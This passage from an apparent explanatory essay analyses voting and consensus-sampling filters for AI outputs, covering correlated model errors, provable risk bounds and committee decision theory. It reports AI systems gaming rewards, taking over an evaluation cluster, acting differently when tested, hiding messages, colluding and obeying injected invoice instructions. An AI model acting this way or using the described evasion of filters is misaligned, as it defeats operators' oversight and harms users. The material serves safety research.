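If that is correct, long and difficult tasks have the most random error for voting to remove. But Hägele and colleagues caution that actions in the world are often irreversible, and an agent usually can't return to an earlier state to try again. For example, software must compare five proposed payments before it sends one, because it can't average five payments that have already gone out. An operator would have to hold back every consequential action until the vote, or give each copy its own duplicate of the environment.

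Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with accurate scoring, with known right answers or tests of whether the code works. They divide bias further into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their experiments. But they worry that this part, which averaging would not reduce, will come to dominate where developers train on a poorly specified objective, because more capable models will have less of the other kinds of error.

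### When agreement is wrong

Even with accurate scoring, a model can give the same wrong answer nearly every time. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model family. The answers were collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who each sampled every assigned question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the largest model's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. About 70% of all its wrong majority answers had this level of agreement, so more samples would not have corrected them.

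GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version, gave answers that agreed with each other less often and were slightly more accurate. High agreement was also a better sign of correctness for it, with 36% of its high-agreement answers wrong on the same questions. Ding suggests, but did not test, that later stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right.

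Many of these mistakes did not depend on a particular prompt. The participants wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the science questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make this share too high. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56% of the questions. An operator could shuffle the options between samples so that a preference for one position doesn't push every vote towards the same answer.

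Adding models from other companies removes only part of the problem. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 and chose the same wrong option on 6, too few to rule out chance.

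A much larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. An operator who replaces weak voters with strong ones may therefore find that each makes fewer errors but that more of the remaining errors are shared.

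Shared errors also weaken filters in which models approve or reject each other's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a judging model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one.

Some of this overlap arises because certain wrong options would tempt almost anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by comparing each pair's shared errors with how often the other models in the study chose the same wrong answers. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more errors than expected.

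Tieman and Markou then looked for a way to choose models that share fewer errors. They measured how much structure two models' writing had in common by testing how much better a program could compress it together than separately, after correcting for how often each character occurs. The excess of shared errors over chance was about half as large in pairs with the least shared structure as in pairs with the most. Selecting pairs whose replies differed in meaning made almost no difference. The compression measure is useful because it doesn't require questions with known answers, but it correlates only weakly with shared errors, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

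In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

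Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, almost ten points above the average model's 74.6%. It was less accurate than the best model partly because votes from models with accuracies below 60% counted as much as Gemini's. But 15 independent voters, each with an accuracy of 74.6%, would have reached a correct majority about 98% of the time, and shared errors account for most of the gap between 98% and 84.3%.

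For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time. Whether a better rule could recover the outvoted correct answers depends on what distinguishes them from lucky guesses.

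### Newer models and training for high scores

Wrong exam answers are an imperfect guide to misaligned behaviour, which developers' reports on newer models measure more directly. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In an automated audit by Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than the Opus model used for comparison. These totals help compare models, but they can't show whether voting would work, since assistants P and Q have the same total. OpenAI's figure could mean that Astra is half as likely as Sol to misbehave on every task, or that it no longer misbehaves on half of the tasks where Sol reliably did.

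Repeating a single scenario is more informative. Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models took harmful actions while following instructions to conduct a cyberattack. It simulated one incident involving Claude Mythos 5 and tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in the simulation. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at what Anthropic calls "concerning rates". Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything. This suggests that failures cluster in particular situations, as in assistant Q, even if the failure rate within them is well below 100%. Because the three Claude models showed the same behaviours in this scenario, a vote among them would probably prevent fewer harmful actions than a vote among independent models with the same failure rates.

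Failure rates measured in tests may also not hold in real use. OpenAI's system card for Astra lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the limits of its alignment results. The news publication Transformer reports that Astra's written reasoning referred to being evaluated much more often than Sol's did, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research thought this weakened its tests. If a model behaves well when it recognises a test and badly when it does not, its failure rate could be low on every test request and high on some real ones. Copies of the model would tend to respond to the same cues, so their failures would coincide.

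Christiano's 2016 proposal treated an agent's misbehaviour as random. In November 2026, Christiano warned of misbehaviour that is much less random. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) introduces the published lectures with a summary. The lectures include the argument that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

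Such training would tend to produce systematic failures. It reinforces whatever raised the score, including tricks that the grader missed, and every copy of the model shares the resulting tendencies. On a request where a trick works, most samples may use it, and a vote would then select the trick over an honest attempt. Including models from other developers would offer limited protection if their training rewards the same tricks. The summary of the lectures cites an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. If several agents in a case like this act alike, comparing them would not reveal the misbehaviour.

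A model that tends to seek high scores may not cheat in most samples, though. If the trick is hard to find, perhaps the model finds it in one sample in twenty, and a majority vote over three samples would reduce the rate of cheating from 5% to 0.7%. The per-sample rate should rise as models get better at finding tricks, and once it exceeds 50%, the same vote would make cheating more frequent. The variance that Hägele and colleagues measured does not count against this concern, because they chose tasks on which cheating the score was not a meaningful part of the error.

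Sampling a model many times on the same opportunity to cheat would show whether it cheats more or less than half the time. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their estimation method to reasoning models and multi-turn conversations. The method requires access to the model's weights, which developers have. However, it counts only the misbehaviour that a judge model detects, so it would miss the cleverer cheating that Christiano describes.

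## How can a filter work when no two outputs are the same?

Self-consistency needs answers that software can match, but essays, code and plans rarely match word for word. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) puts a typical model's vocabulary at about 50,000 tokens, which allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ different replies of 100 tokens. If five samples produce five different essays, each essay gets one vote and there is no majority.

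Approval voting, which Christiano proposed for his groups of agents, avoids this problem but depends on voters recognising a bad text when they read it. An operator can also count votes on smaller pieces of text, or compare how likely different models are to write the same text.

### Counting shared passages

In *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025) sampled five replies to each request and lined them up with an algorithm that biologists use to align protein sequences. Where the wording differed, a second model judged whether the passages meant the same thing. The program kept the passages shared by a chosen fraction of the replies, and the second model corrected the grammar of what was left.

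This works well against invented facts, because a model tends to invent different ones each time. When users asked for scientific references to support a false claim, Qwen2.5-72B supplied them 76% of the time. Requiring support from half of the replies reduced that to 11%. In short biographies, a higher threshold made the remaining facts more reliable but also removed more true ones.

A mathematical solution stops making sense if a program cuts it up, so for mathematics Ghosh and colleagues used the disagreements only to show the model where to look for errors. The model discarded the solutions it judged faulty and wrote a final answer from the rest. Sometimes the final answer was wrong even though at least one of the five solutions was right. In all those cases, the model had discarded every correct solution. In a sample of 25 such failures, an average of only 1.3 of the five solutions were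 correct.

### Comparing probabilities

A language model can calculate how likely it would be to write any given text, even one that another model wrote, by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the successive tokens. Two models can therefore agree without producing the same text.

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares two models' probabilities to prevent the reproduction of copyrighted works. The method splits the training data so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined system gives every output a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities. Suppose each model outputs a different memorised poem half the time, and otherwise both write from the same range of harmless texts. Neither model would write the other's poem, so the lower probability for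 each poem is practically zero and the combined system produces only the harmless texts.

Consensus sampling, the procedure of Kalai and colleagues, extends this to k models, of which the operator assumes that at least s are safe without knowing which:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a candidate.
2. Have all k models calculate the probability that they would have written it.
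3. Accept the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest scores divided by the average of all k scores.
4. After a rejection, start again with a new candidate. After R rejections, abstain.

For example, an operator might use three models and assume that two of them are safe. The models give one candidate scores of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.06. The two lowest scores average 0.045 and all three average 0.05, so the procedure accepts the candidate 90% of the time. Scores for long texts are far smaller, but only their ratios matter. Another candidate scores 0.3, 0.001 and 0.001. Its two lowest scores average 0.001 and all three average about 0.1, so the procedure accepts it about 1% of the time.

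An operator who used a randomly chosen model would get the second candidate about 10% of the time. One round of consensus sampling returns it 0.1% of the time, because it must be sampled and then accepted. These rates don't depend on whether the first model planted a security flaw in that text or was the only one to include a correct warning.

Unlike a majority vote, consensus sampling achieves nothing with copies of a single model. Three copies of assistant P, which has a 1% chance of misbehaving on any request, would all give the same score to any given text, so the procedure would accept every candidate and the 1% chance of misbehaviour would remain. To remove a bad output, the operator needs models that differ in how likely they are to produce it.

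### What the guarantee covers

Kalai and colleagues prove an upper limit on the risk. The chance that a given text comes up in one round is the average of all k scores. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability cancels that average, so the chance that the round returns the text is the average of the s lowest scores. This can't exceed the average score from any particular group of s models, including the s safest. Adding up over all unsafe texts, the chance that one round returns something unsafe is at most the average risk of the s safest models. Over R rounds:

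risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

If two models plant a security flaw in one program in a million and the third plants one in every program, ten rounds return a flawed program at most once in 100,000 requests. The limit holds for any set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" or be able to spot the flaw. This is useful because a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image or text that inspecting the output provably can't reveal, but the model that hid the message gives that output a much higher score than the others do.

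The guarantee is useful only if the safe models' risk is far below 1/R. If they make a certain mistake 5% of the time, ten rounds give a limit of 50% on the filter's risk of making it. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly against misalignment, such as deliberate sabotage, which a safe model should almost never commit. It also protects against a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, unless an attacker planted the same one in more than k − s of the models. They expect less protection against jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks work on many models at once.

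Repeated use weakens the protection. A malicious model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information per response, which is four bits when R is 15. A 20-digit card number takes 67 bits to encode, so in the worst case the model could leak the whole number in 17 responses.

Kalai and colleagues use Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted, to show why a lone "genius" model can't simply be trusted. The generator looked like the most elegant option, but years later it turned out to contain a backdoor from the National Security Agency. The same history includes warranted dissent from the cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who pointed out the possible backdoor in 2007, when the generator was an official standard.

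Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule based on the models' probabilities can match theirs on both abstention and worst-case risk. To keep more of the good outputs that only one model supports, such as a warning, a rule would have to abstain more often, accept more risk from a single misaligned model, or use information beyond those probabilities.

### When the models have too little in common

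The price of the guarantee is abstention. Let Z be the sum, over all possible texts, of the average of the s lowest scores. This is the chance that one round returns anything at all, so the procedure abstains with probability

(1 − Z)^R

Z is 1 if all the models are identical. In the three-model example, Z is 0 if no two models could ever write the same text.

When most of the models are safe, their overlap sets a minimum for Z. The overlap is the sum, over all texts, of the lowest probability any safe model gives that text. If two safe models out of three overlap by 20%, Z is at least 0.1, whatever the third does. The procedure then abstains at most 35% of the time with 10 rounds and at most 1% with 44, but the extra rounds multiply the limit on risk by 4.4. Asking again after an abstention has the same effect as adding rounds.

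Small differences in habit can eliminate nearly all the overlap in long texts. Suppose one source flips a fair coin and another flips a coin that lands heads 52% of the time. Their sequences overlap by about 87% over 64 flips, 11% over 6,400, and less than one part in a million over 64,000. Language models may overlap somewhat more because they adapt to what they have already written. For instance, most models will continue with a style of punctuation once a text has used it. But Vyas and colleagues found very little overlap even between language models trained by the same method.

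Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap. Large models could write short hints for a small, trusted model that produces the text. The large models would then check whether the text is valid. Short or tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas, also overlap more.

### Tests on images and medical advice

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images. For each of 30 prompts, two sources generated ordinary images and one hid a fictitious card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four.

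This was an easy test. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The third was conspicuous because it assigned a probability of one to its own image and zero to everything else. It could still cause abstentions by giving every ordinary image a score of zero. Z was therefore only about one half, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50% with one round and 6% with four, which is compatible with the results from 30 prompts.

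In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on text. They further trained six copies of a small language model on separate sets of medical advice, five containing bad advice and one containing good advice. Consensus sampling, set to assume only one safe model and allowed 20 rounds, answered 89 of 320 medical requests, and two of those answers were bad. The low rate of bad advice came mainly from leaving the other 231 requests unanswered.

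A second experiment used four models that had learned both to give medical advice and to classify short commands by what the user wanted. With the same settings, consensus sampling returned about 90% of the classifications but answered at most 2 of 80 medical requests. When three of the four models had learned good advice and the procedure assumed three safe models, it answered 78 of the 80 medical requests, one of them badly. But the three good models had learned from the same data and differed only in the random seed used for training, so models from different companies would probably overlap less.

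Another limitation is that many commercial services don't provide the probabilities. For a model that reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, which is impractical to calculate. When Narang and colleagues tested a related method on the commercial model Kimi K2.6, they switched its reasoning off.

### Agreement on each token

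One unusual word can make consensus sampling reject a whole text. Narang and colleagues trained two models to begin their replies with a label, "Eagle:" for one and "Topaz:" for the other, and to end them with a joke. Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, even with 64 attempts at each, because neither model would have written the other's label.

Combining the models at every token avoids this. Each model reads the text so far and gives probabilities for the next token. For each possible token, the program takes the lowest probability that any model gave it. It then rescales these probabilities so that they add up to one, draws a token and repeats. With this rule, the two models answered every request. None of the 320 replies contained a label, and 305 kept the joke.

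The guarantee becomes weaker, however. If the lowest probabilities add up to 0.95 before rescaling, a token can be 1/0.95 times as likely as under the safest model. Over 100 such tokens these factors multiply, so a particular harmful text could be almost 170 times as likely as under the safest model. In the test with three bad medical models and one good one, this rule produced bad advice on 13 of 80 requests. A variant keeps a change from the original model only if all the further-trained models changed in the same direction, and otherwise uses the original. It produced bad advice on only 3 requests, because the original model rarely gave bad advice.

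The number of models that must agree determines which behaviours survive. When three of four models had learned to add the joke, a rule requiring all four to agree produced it in none of 128 replies, while a rule requiring three produced it in 104. But with three bad medical models, the rule requiring three gave bad advice on 36 of 80 requests. Narang and colleagues assume that more models share the useful behaviour than share any harmful one. That assumption doesn't cover warranted dissent, where only one model has the useful behaviour.

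Ghitu and Wicker instead count votes on each token, to protect against attackers who tamper with training data. They divide the data among many models, so that changing one training example affects only one model's vote. Each altered example can reduce the leading token's margin by at most two votes, so an attacker who alters k examples can't change the result if that margin is at least 2k + 1. In their tests of practical attacks, this method reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. However, the system is slow because all the models must run for every token.

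Requiring exact agreement on tokens is also stricter than requiring agreement in meaning. Ghitu and Wicker compare two replies, one advising the user to clean a surface with bleach and water, and the other to mix bleach and ammonia, which is dangerous. The first begins with "You" and the second with "To", but this difference is unrelated to the danger. Narang and colleagues partly solved this problem by letting similar continuations support each other. When one model introduced its joke with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", only 5 of 128 replies kept the joke when tokens had to match exactly, compared with 111 when they were matched by meaning.

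### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* that consensus sampling abstains too often for ordinary work, and that unsafe models can collude to make good answers less likely to pass by giving them very low scores. Their alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always returns an output.

It begins with the same R rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it shortlists up to s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the n − s highest scores, where n is the number of models, and returns the candidate with the largest sum. In an optional feedback step, if someone later finds that a response was unsafe, the system excludes from similar tasks the model that gave it the highest score.

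The final choice can do the opposite of what the filter is meant to do. In the earlier example with three models and s = 2, suppose that there are two rounds and both candidates fail. Both reach the shortlist, and the sum consists of only the highest score. The candidate that all three models supported gets 0.06 and the one that only one model supported gets 0.3, so the system returns the candidate with less support. This would help if that candidate contained a warning that only one model raised, but it would also let through a flaw that one model had planted.

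Cui and colleagues prove an upper limit on risk that adds one term to the original guarantee. This term is the rate at which consensus sampling would have abstained, (1 − Z)^R, multiplied by the chance that the final choice is unsafe. It is negligible with plenty of overlap and enough rounds, but it can make up most of the risk when there is little overlap.

They compared the two methods in simulations, using probabilities from real models for the safe models and artificially altered versions for the unsafe ones. Their "safe rate" counts an abstention as a failure. Separating abstentions from responses written by unsafe models gives a different picture:

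| Method and setting | From a safe model | No response | From an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling, safe majority | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling, safe majority | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Consensus sampling, collusion | 1% | 83% | 16% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling, collusion | 68% | 0% | 32% |

Reliable Consensus Sampling returned far more responses from safe models, and these made up a larger share of its output. But it also returned about twice as many responses from unsafe models per request. The figures show which model wrote each response, not whether the response was harmful, so the 8% and 16% do not contradict the guarantee of Kalai and colleagues.

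Which method is better depends on how much harm an unsafe response does. With a safe majority, Reliable Consensus Sampling gains about seven safe responses for each additional unsafe one. If an abstention does no harm beyond the lost answer, the trade is worthwhile as long as an unsafe response does less than seven times as much harm as a safe one does good. Under collusion, the threshold is about four times. The trade may be acceptable for drafting emails, but not for software that controls payments.

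A majority vote involves a similar tradeoff, because it also returns an answer when the voters disagree. If the majority is wrong, the result looks like any other answer, and nobody may notice until it has done damage. When the filter abstains, the operator at least knows that an answer is missing, and a person can take over the request. But at the 72% abstention rate in these simulations, people would have to handle most requests.

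## Can the vote count tell a harmful deviation from a warranted one?

Suppose the company with five copies of an assistant wants a rule that stops the payment in case A and keeps the refusal to delete records in case B. If the rule uses only the number of copies on each side, it receives the same input in both cases, four against one. It must follow the majority in both, follow the lone copy in both, or abstain in both. Following the majority deletes the records, and following the lone copy sends the money. Changing the threshold does not help, because both cases still get the same decision. Nor does adding copies, if they split 80 to 20 on both requests.

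Asking the voters how sure they are may not resolve this symmetry, even though a copy that has read a court order should be more confident than one that has gone wrong by chance. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proved that votes and confidences together can be insufficient to identify the right answer, even if every voter reasons perfectly. The paper compares the questions "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" (no, it is Harrisburg) and "Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina?" (yes). In its model, each voter knows beforehand how likely the answer is to be yes, receives a private hint, and votes as the hint suggests.

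| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes before any hint | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if yes is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if no is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Correct answer | no | yes |
| Actual share voting yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of a yes voter | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of a no voter | 5/6 | 5/6 |

The two questions get the same votes and confidences but have opposite correct answers. They differ in how many yes votes to expect. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% of voters would say yes, so two thirds is low for Philadelphia, whereas it is high for Columbia. When Prelec and colleagues asked people these questions, most wrongly said yes about Philadelphia, and the two sides were about equally confident. The minority probably knew one more fact, that the capital is Harrisburg.

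### What majority rule takes for granted

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, identified what a person accepts by choosing majority rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, it is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
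- Anonymity: if voters trade votes with one another, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is tied or winning and a voter moves towards it, that option wins.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the counts matter. Suppose the votes split evenly and the rule picks option x. If all voters switch sides, the counts are still even, so the rule must pick x again, but neutrality requires it to pick the other option. An even split must therefore be a tie. One more vote for either side breaks the tie, and further votes for that side can't undo the win.

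*A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List, 2004) extends the theorem to any number of options when each voter names just one. Choosing the option with the most votes, as self-consistency does, is then the only rule that meets the conditions.

In an election, anonymity and neutrality are matters of fairness. Copies of an assistant have no such claim to equal treatment, so an operator should keep these conditions only where they fit the facts. Anonymity fits if the voters are equally reliable and have equally good evidence, and neutrality fits if the two possible mistakes are about equally likely and equally serious. Goodin and List limit their defence to ordinary elections and accept that some expert panels and juries may need other rules.

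For each of May's conditions, Hansen's slides (2009) give a rule that breaks it. Counting one person's vote twice breaks anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority for one particular option breaks neutrality, as a presumption of innocence does in a jury trial. Requiring unanimity for any decision breaks positive responsiveness, because a shift from 3–2 to 4–1 still leaves no decision. Unanimity with abstention is a rule of this kind, and it returns nothing in both case A and case B. To handle the two cases differently, the company must treat voters unequally, treat options unequally, or use information beyond the votes. Treating options unequally would work here, since the lone copy wants to act in case A and to refrain in case B.

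Unequal voters call for unequal weights. When voters err independently, the best weight for each is the logarithm of its odds of being right, a result that *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* takes as its starting point. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the version for K possible answers. A model with accuracy x gets the weight

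ln((K − 1) · x / (1 − x))

A model that only guesses has an accuracy of 1/K and gets a weight of zero. With two options, suppose four voters are each right 60% of the time, and a fifth, who disagrees with them, is right 95% of the time. The four votes together give odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, for their answer, and the fifth gives odds of 19 to 1 for the other. If both options were equally likely beforehand, the lone voter has a 79% chance of being right.

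Copies of one model have the same average accuracy, so their votes get equal weight. Ai and colleagues prove that when voters are equally accurate and their errors are independent, no rule based on the answers beats a majority vote. Turkmen and colleagues find that the majority is still the best guess in their model of correlated errors, because the correlation favours neither answer. If the company has only the votes of five similar copies, the majority is usually its best guess about which answer is correct, even though following it loses the records in case B.

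Prelec and colleagues obtain more information by asking each voter to predict how the others will vote. Their rule picks the answer that turns out to be more popular than predicted. In the Philadelphia model, yes voters expect 86% of the votes to be yes and no voters expect 71%. The actual share is 67%, which is below both predictions, so the rule picks no. In the Columbia model, the predictions are 50% and 25%, and the rule picks yes. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, this rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote of the same people.

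It is unclear whether the method would help with language models. In the setting that Ai and colleagues analyse, majority voting gives the correct answer a larger expected lead than this method does. They suggest that language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds. But their version estimates the models' predictions instead of asking for them. The estimates come from how often the models agree across a whole set of questions with shuffled answer options, so they can't reflect a misleading feature of one question, such as Philadelphia being famous. Kim and colleagues' finding that models often choose the same wrong option also suggests that shared biases are far from negligible.

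### Base rates and stakes

Even if an operator can't tell which deviations are harmful, it may be able to estimate how many are. Suppose that an assistant produces 400 lone deviations in a year, of which 300 are harmful and 100 are warranted dissent. Each harmful one costs H if the software carries it out, and each warranted one costs L if the filter removes it. Carrying out all 400 costs 300H and removing all 400 costs 100L, so filtering pays when

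300H > 100L

or, in other words, when losing a warranted dissent costs less than three times as much as a harmful action. If H is $10,000 and L is $20,000, the filter reduces the annual cost from $3 million to $2 million. If L is $50,000, it raises the cost to $5 million. The vote is 4 to 1 every time, so the count plays no part in the difference.

A third option is to send all 400 cases to a person. At $1,000 each, this costs $400,000, which is cheaper than either automatic rule if the person usually decides correctly.

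The numbers of harmful and warranted deviations also change over time. If the developer eliminates most of the random failures, there might be 30 harmful deviations a year and still 100 warranted ones. Filtering is then worthwhile only if the loss from removing a warranted dissent is less than 0.3H. A filter that helped with an unreliable model can therefore do more harm than good with a more reliable one. To find out whether this has happened, the company would have to record the removed outputs and have someone examine a sample of them.

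Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, derived this kind of rule for a firm with two reviewers who can tell each other only whether they approve of a project. A share a of the projects is good. A good project earns x₁ and a bad one loses x₂. Each reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂. If the reviewers disagree, the firm should go ahead when

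a · x₁ · p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a) · x₂ · p₂(1 − p₂)

The left side is proportional to the expected gain from good projects that split the reviewers, and the right side to the expected loss from bad ones.

In larger groups, the count does carry evidence. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied committees of n members that accept a project if at least k approve. They summarise the base rates and stakes in one number, β = (1 − a)x₂ / (a·x₁), which is the potential loss from all the bad projects divided by the potential gain from all the good ones. If members err independently, a project with exactly k approvals is worth accepting when

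(p₁/p₂)^k · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))^(n − k) ≥ β

For five members who each approve 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, the left side takes these values:

| Approvals out of five | Accept if β is at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/64 |
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 5 | 1,024 |

A five-member committee should use simple majority when β is 1, require four approvals when β is 10, and require all five when β is 100. A proposal with one supporter should go ahead only if the potential gains are at least 64 times the potential losses. This is a good argument for conformity, because few lone proposals have a ratio that high. As the committee grows, the best threshold moves closer to a bare majority. When β is 100, a committee of 21 needs only 13 approvals.

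All of this assumes that the votes are independent. If the four members who oppose a proposal have the same blind spot, their votes may amount to a single judgement. With one independent vote on each side, the factor falls from 64 to 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the decision depends only on the base rates and stakes. According to Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, an efficient committee must also weigh differences in competence, alongside prior probabilities and the consequences of each error.

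### Deviations that repeat

A count can do better than the symmetry argument suggests if the two kinds of deviation occur at different rates. Suppose random harm appears in 1% of samples on any request, while something in a particular request, such as a legal notice in an attachment, prompts a warranted objection in 30% of samples. The operator draws five samples and flags any minority output that appears at least twice. With a rate of ε per sample, the probability of a flag is

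1 − (1 − ε)⁵ − 5ε(1 − ε)⁴

The test catches the random harm about 0.1% of the time and the objection about 47% of the time. With 20 samples and a threshold of three, it still catches the random harm 0.1% of the time, but it catches the objection 96% of the time.

The improvement is large even when such requests are rare. If one request in 100 contains a notice of this kind, about 7% of the deviations that appear exactly once in five samples are warranted objections, compared with about 83% of those that appear at least twice. The company could discard single deviations and send repeated ones to a person, who would see about one request in 180.

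The test distinguishes noise from a response to something in the request, but harmful responses can repeat too. If instructions in a forged invoice lead 30% of the copies to pay it, the test flags the payment 47% of the time, as often as it flags the objection. At the 28% failure rate that Angell and colleagues found for one reworded request, two or more of five samples would be harmful 43% of the time. Repetition is therefore a reason to examine the minority's proposal but not to carry it out, since an operator who did so would make such attacks more effective.

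The test can also miss warranted dissent. If a copy opens the folder with the court order in only 1% of runs, refusals based on that order are as rare as random harm, and no threshold on the number of repetitions can separate the two. A better test would compare what the copies had read.

### Voters with different facts

Copies of a model that receive the same prompt and use no tools have the same evidence. Their answers differ only because of random sampling, so a lone deviation is more often noise than insight. Copies that search files or the web soon gather different evidence, but one that finds the decisive document still gets only one vote.

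Social psychologists study this situation with hidden-profile tasks. Every member of a group receives the same facts, which favour a wrong option. Each member also receives some facts that nobody else has, and these reveal the right option when the group combines them. The members don't know that their information differs.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose whether to take refuge in West City (across a bridge), in East Town (through a tunnel) or on North Hill. All four know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill and that the other two places are ready to receive people. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that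 a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a large fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, but each agent alone has little reason to choose the hill.

In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), agents voted on these tasks without discussion, and across 12 models the most common answer was right on only 5% to 16% of the tasks. For every model, the vote was right less often than the average agent, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, 15.8% of individual votes were right, but only 7.7% of group decisions were, so at least half of the right votes must have been cast in groups that chose a wrong answer. When every agent had all the facts, a vote by the same model was right 95% of the time.

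These figures don't measure how often votes fail in ordinary work, because Li and colleagues chose most of the tasks because they showed this effect. They had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidate tasks and kept 57 that its agents got right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% with the facts divided among them. The tasks are also harder than case B, where a single document settles the question. On a hidden-profile task, a lone right vote may be a guess, and sometimes nobody votes for the right answer, so there is no dissent for a filter to remove or keep.

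Li and colleagues also let the agents talk, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, mostly from 2025. After discussion, the groups' accuracy averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Larger groups gained less from talking. With GPT-4.1, discussion added 35 percentage points to accuracy in groups of three but less than one point in groups of seven.

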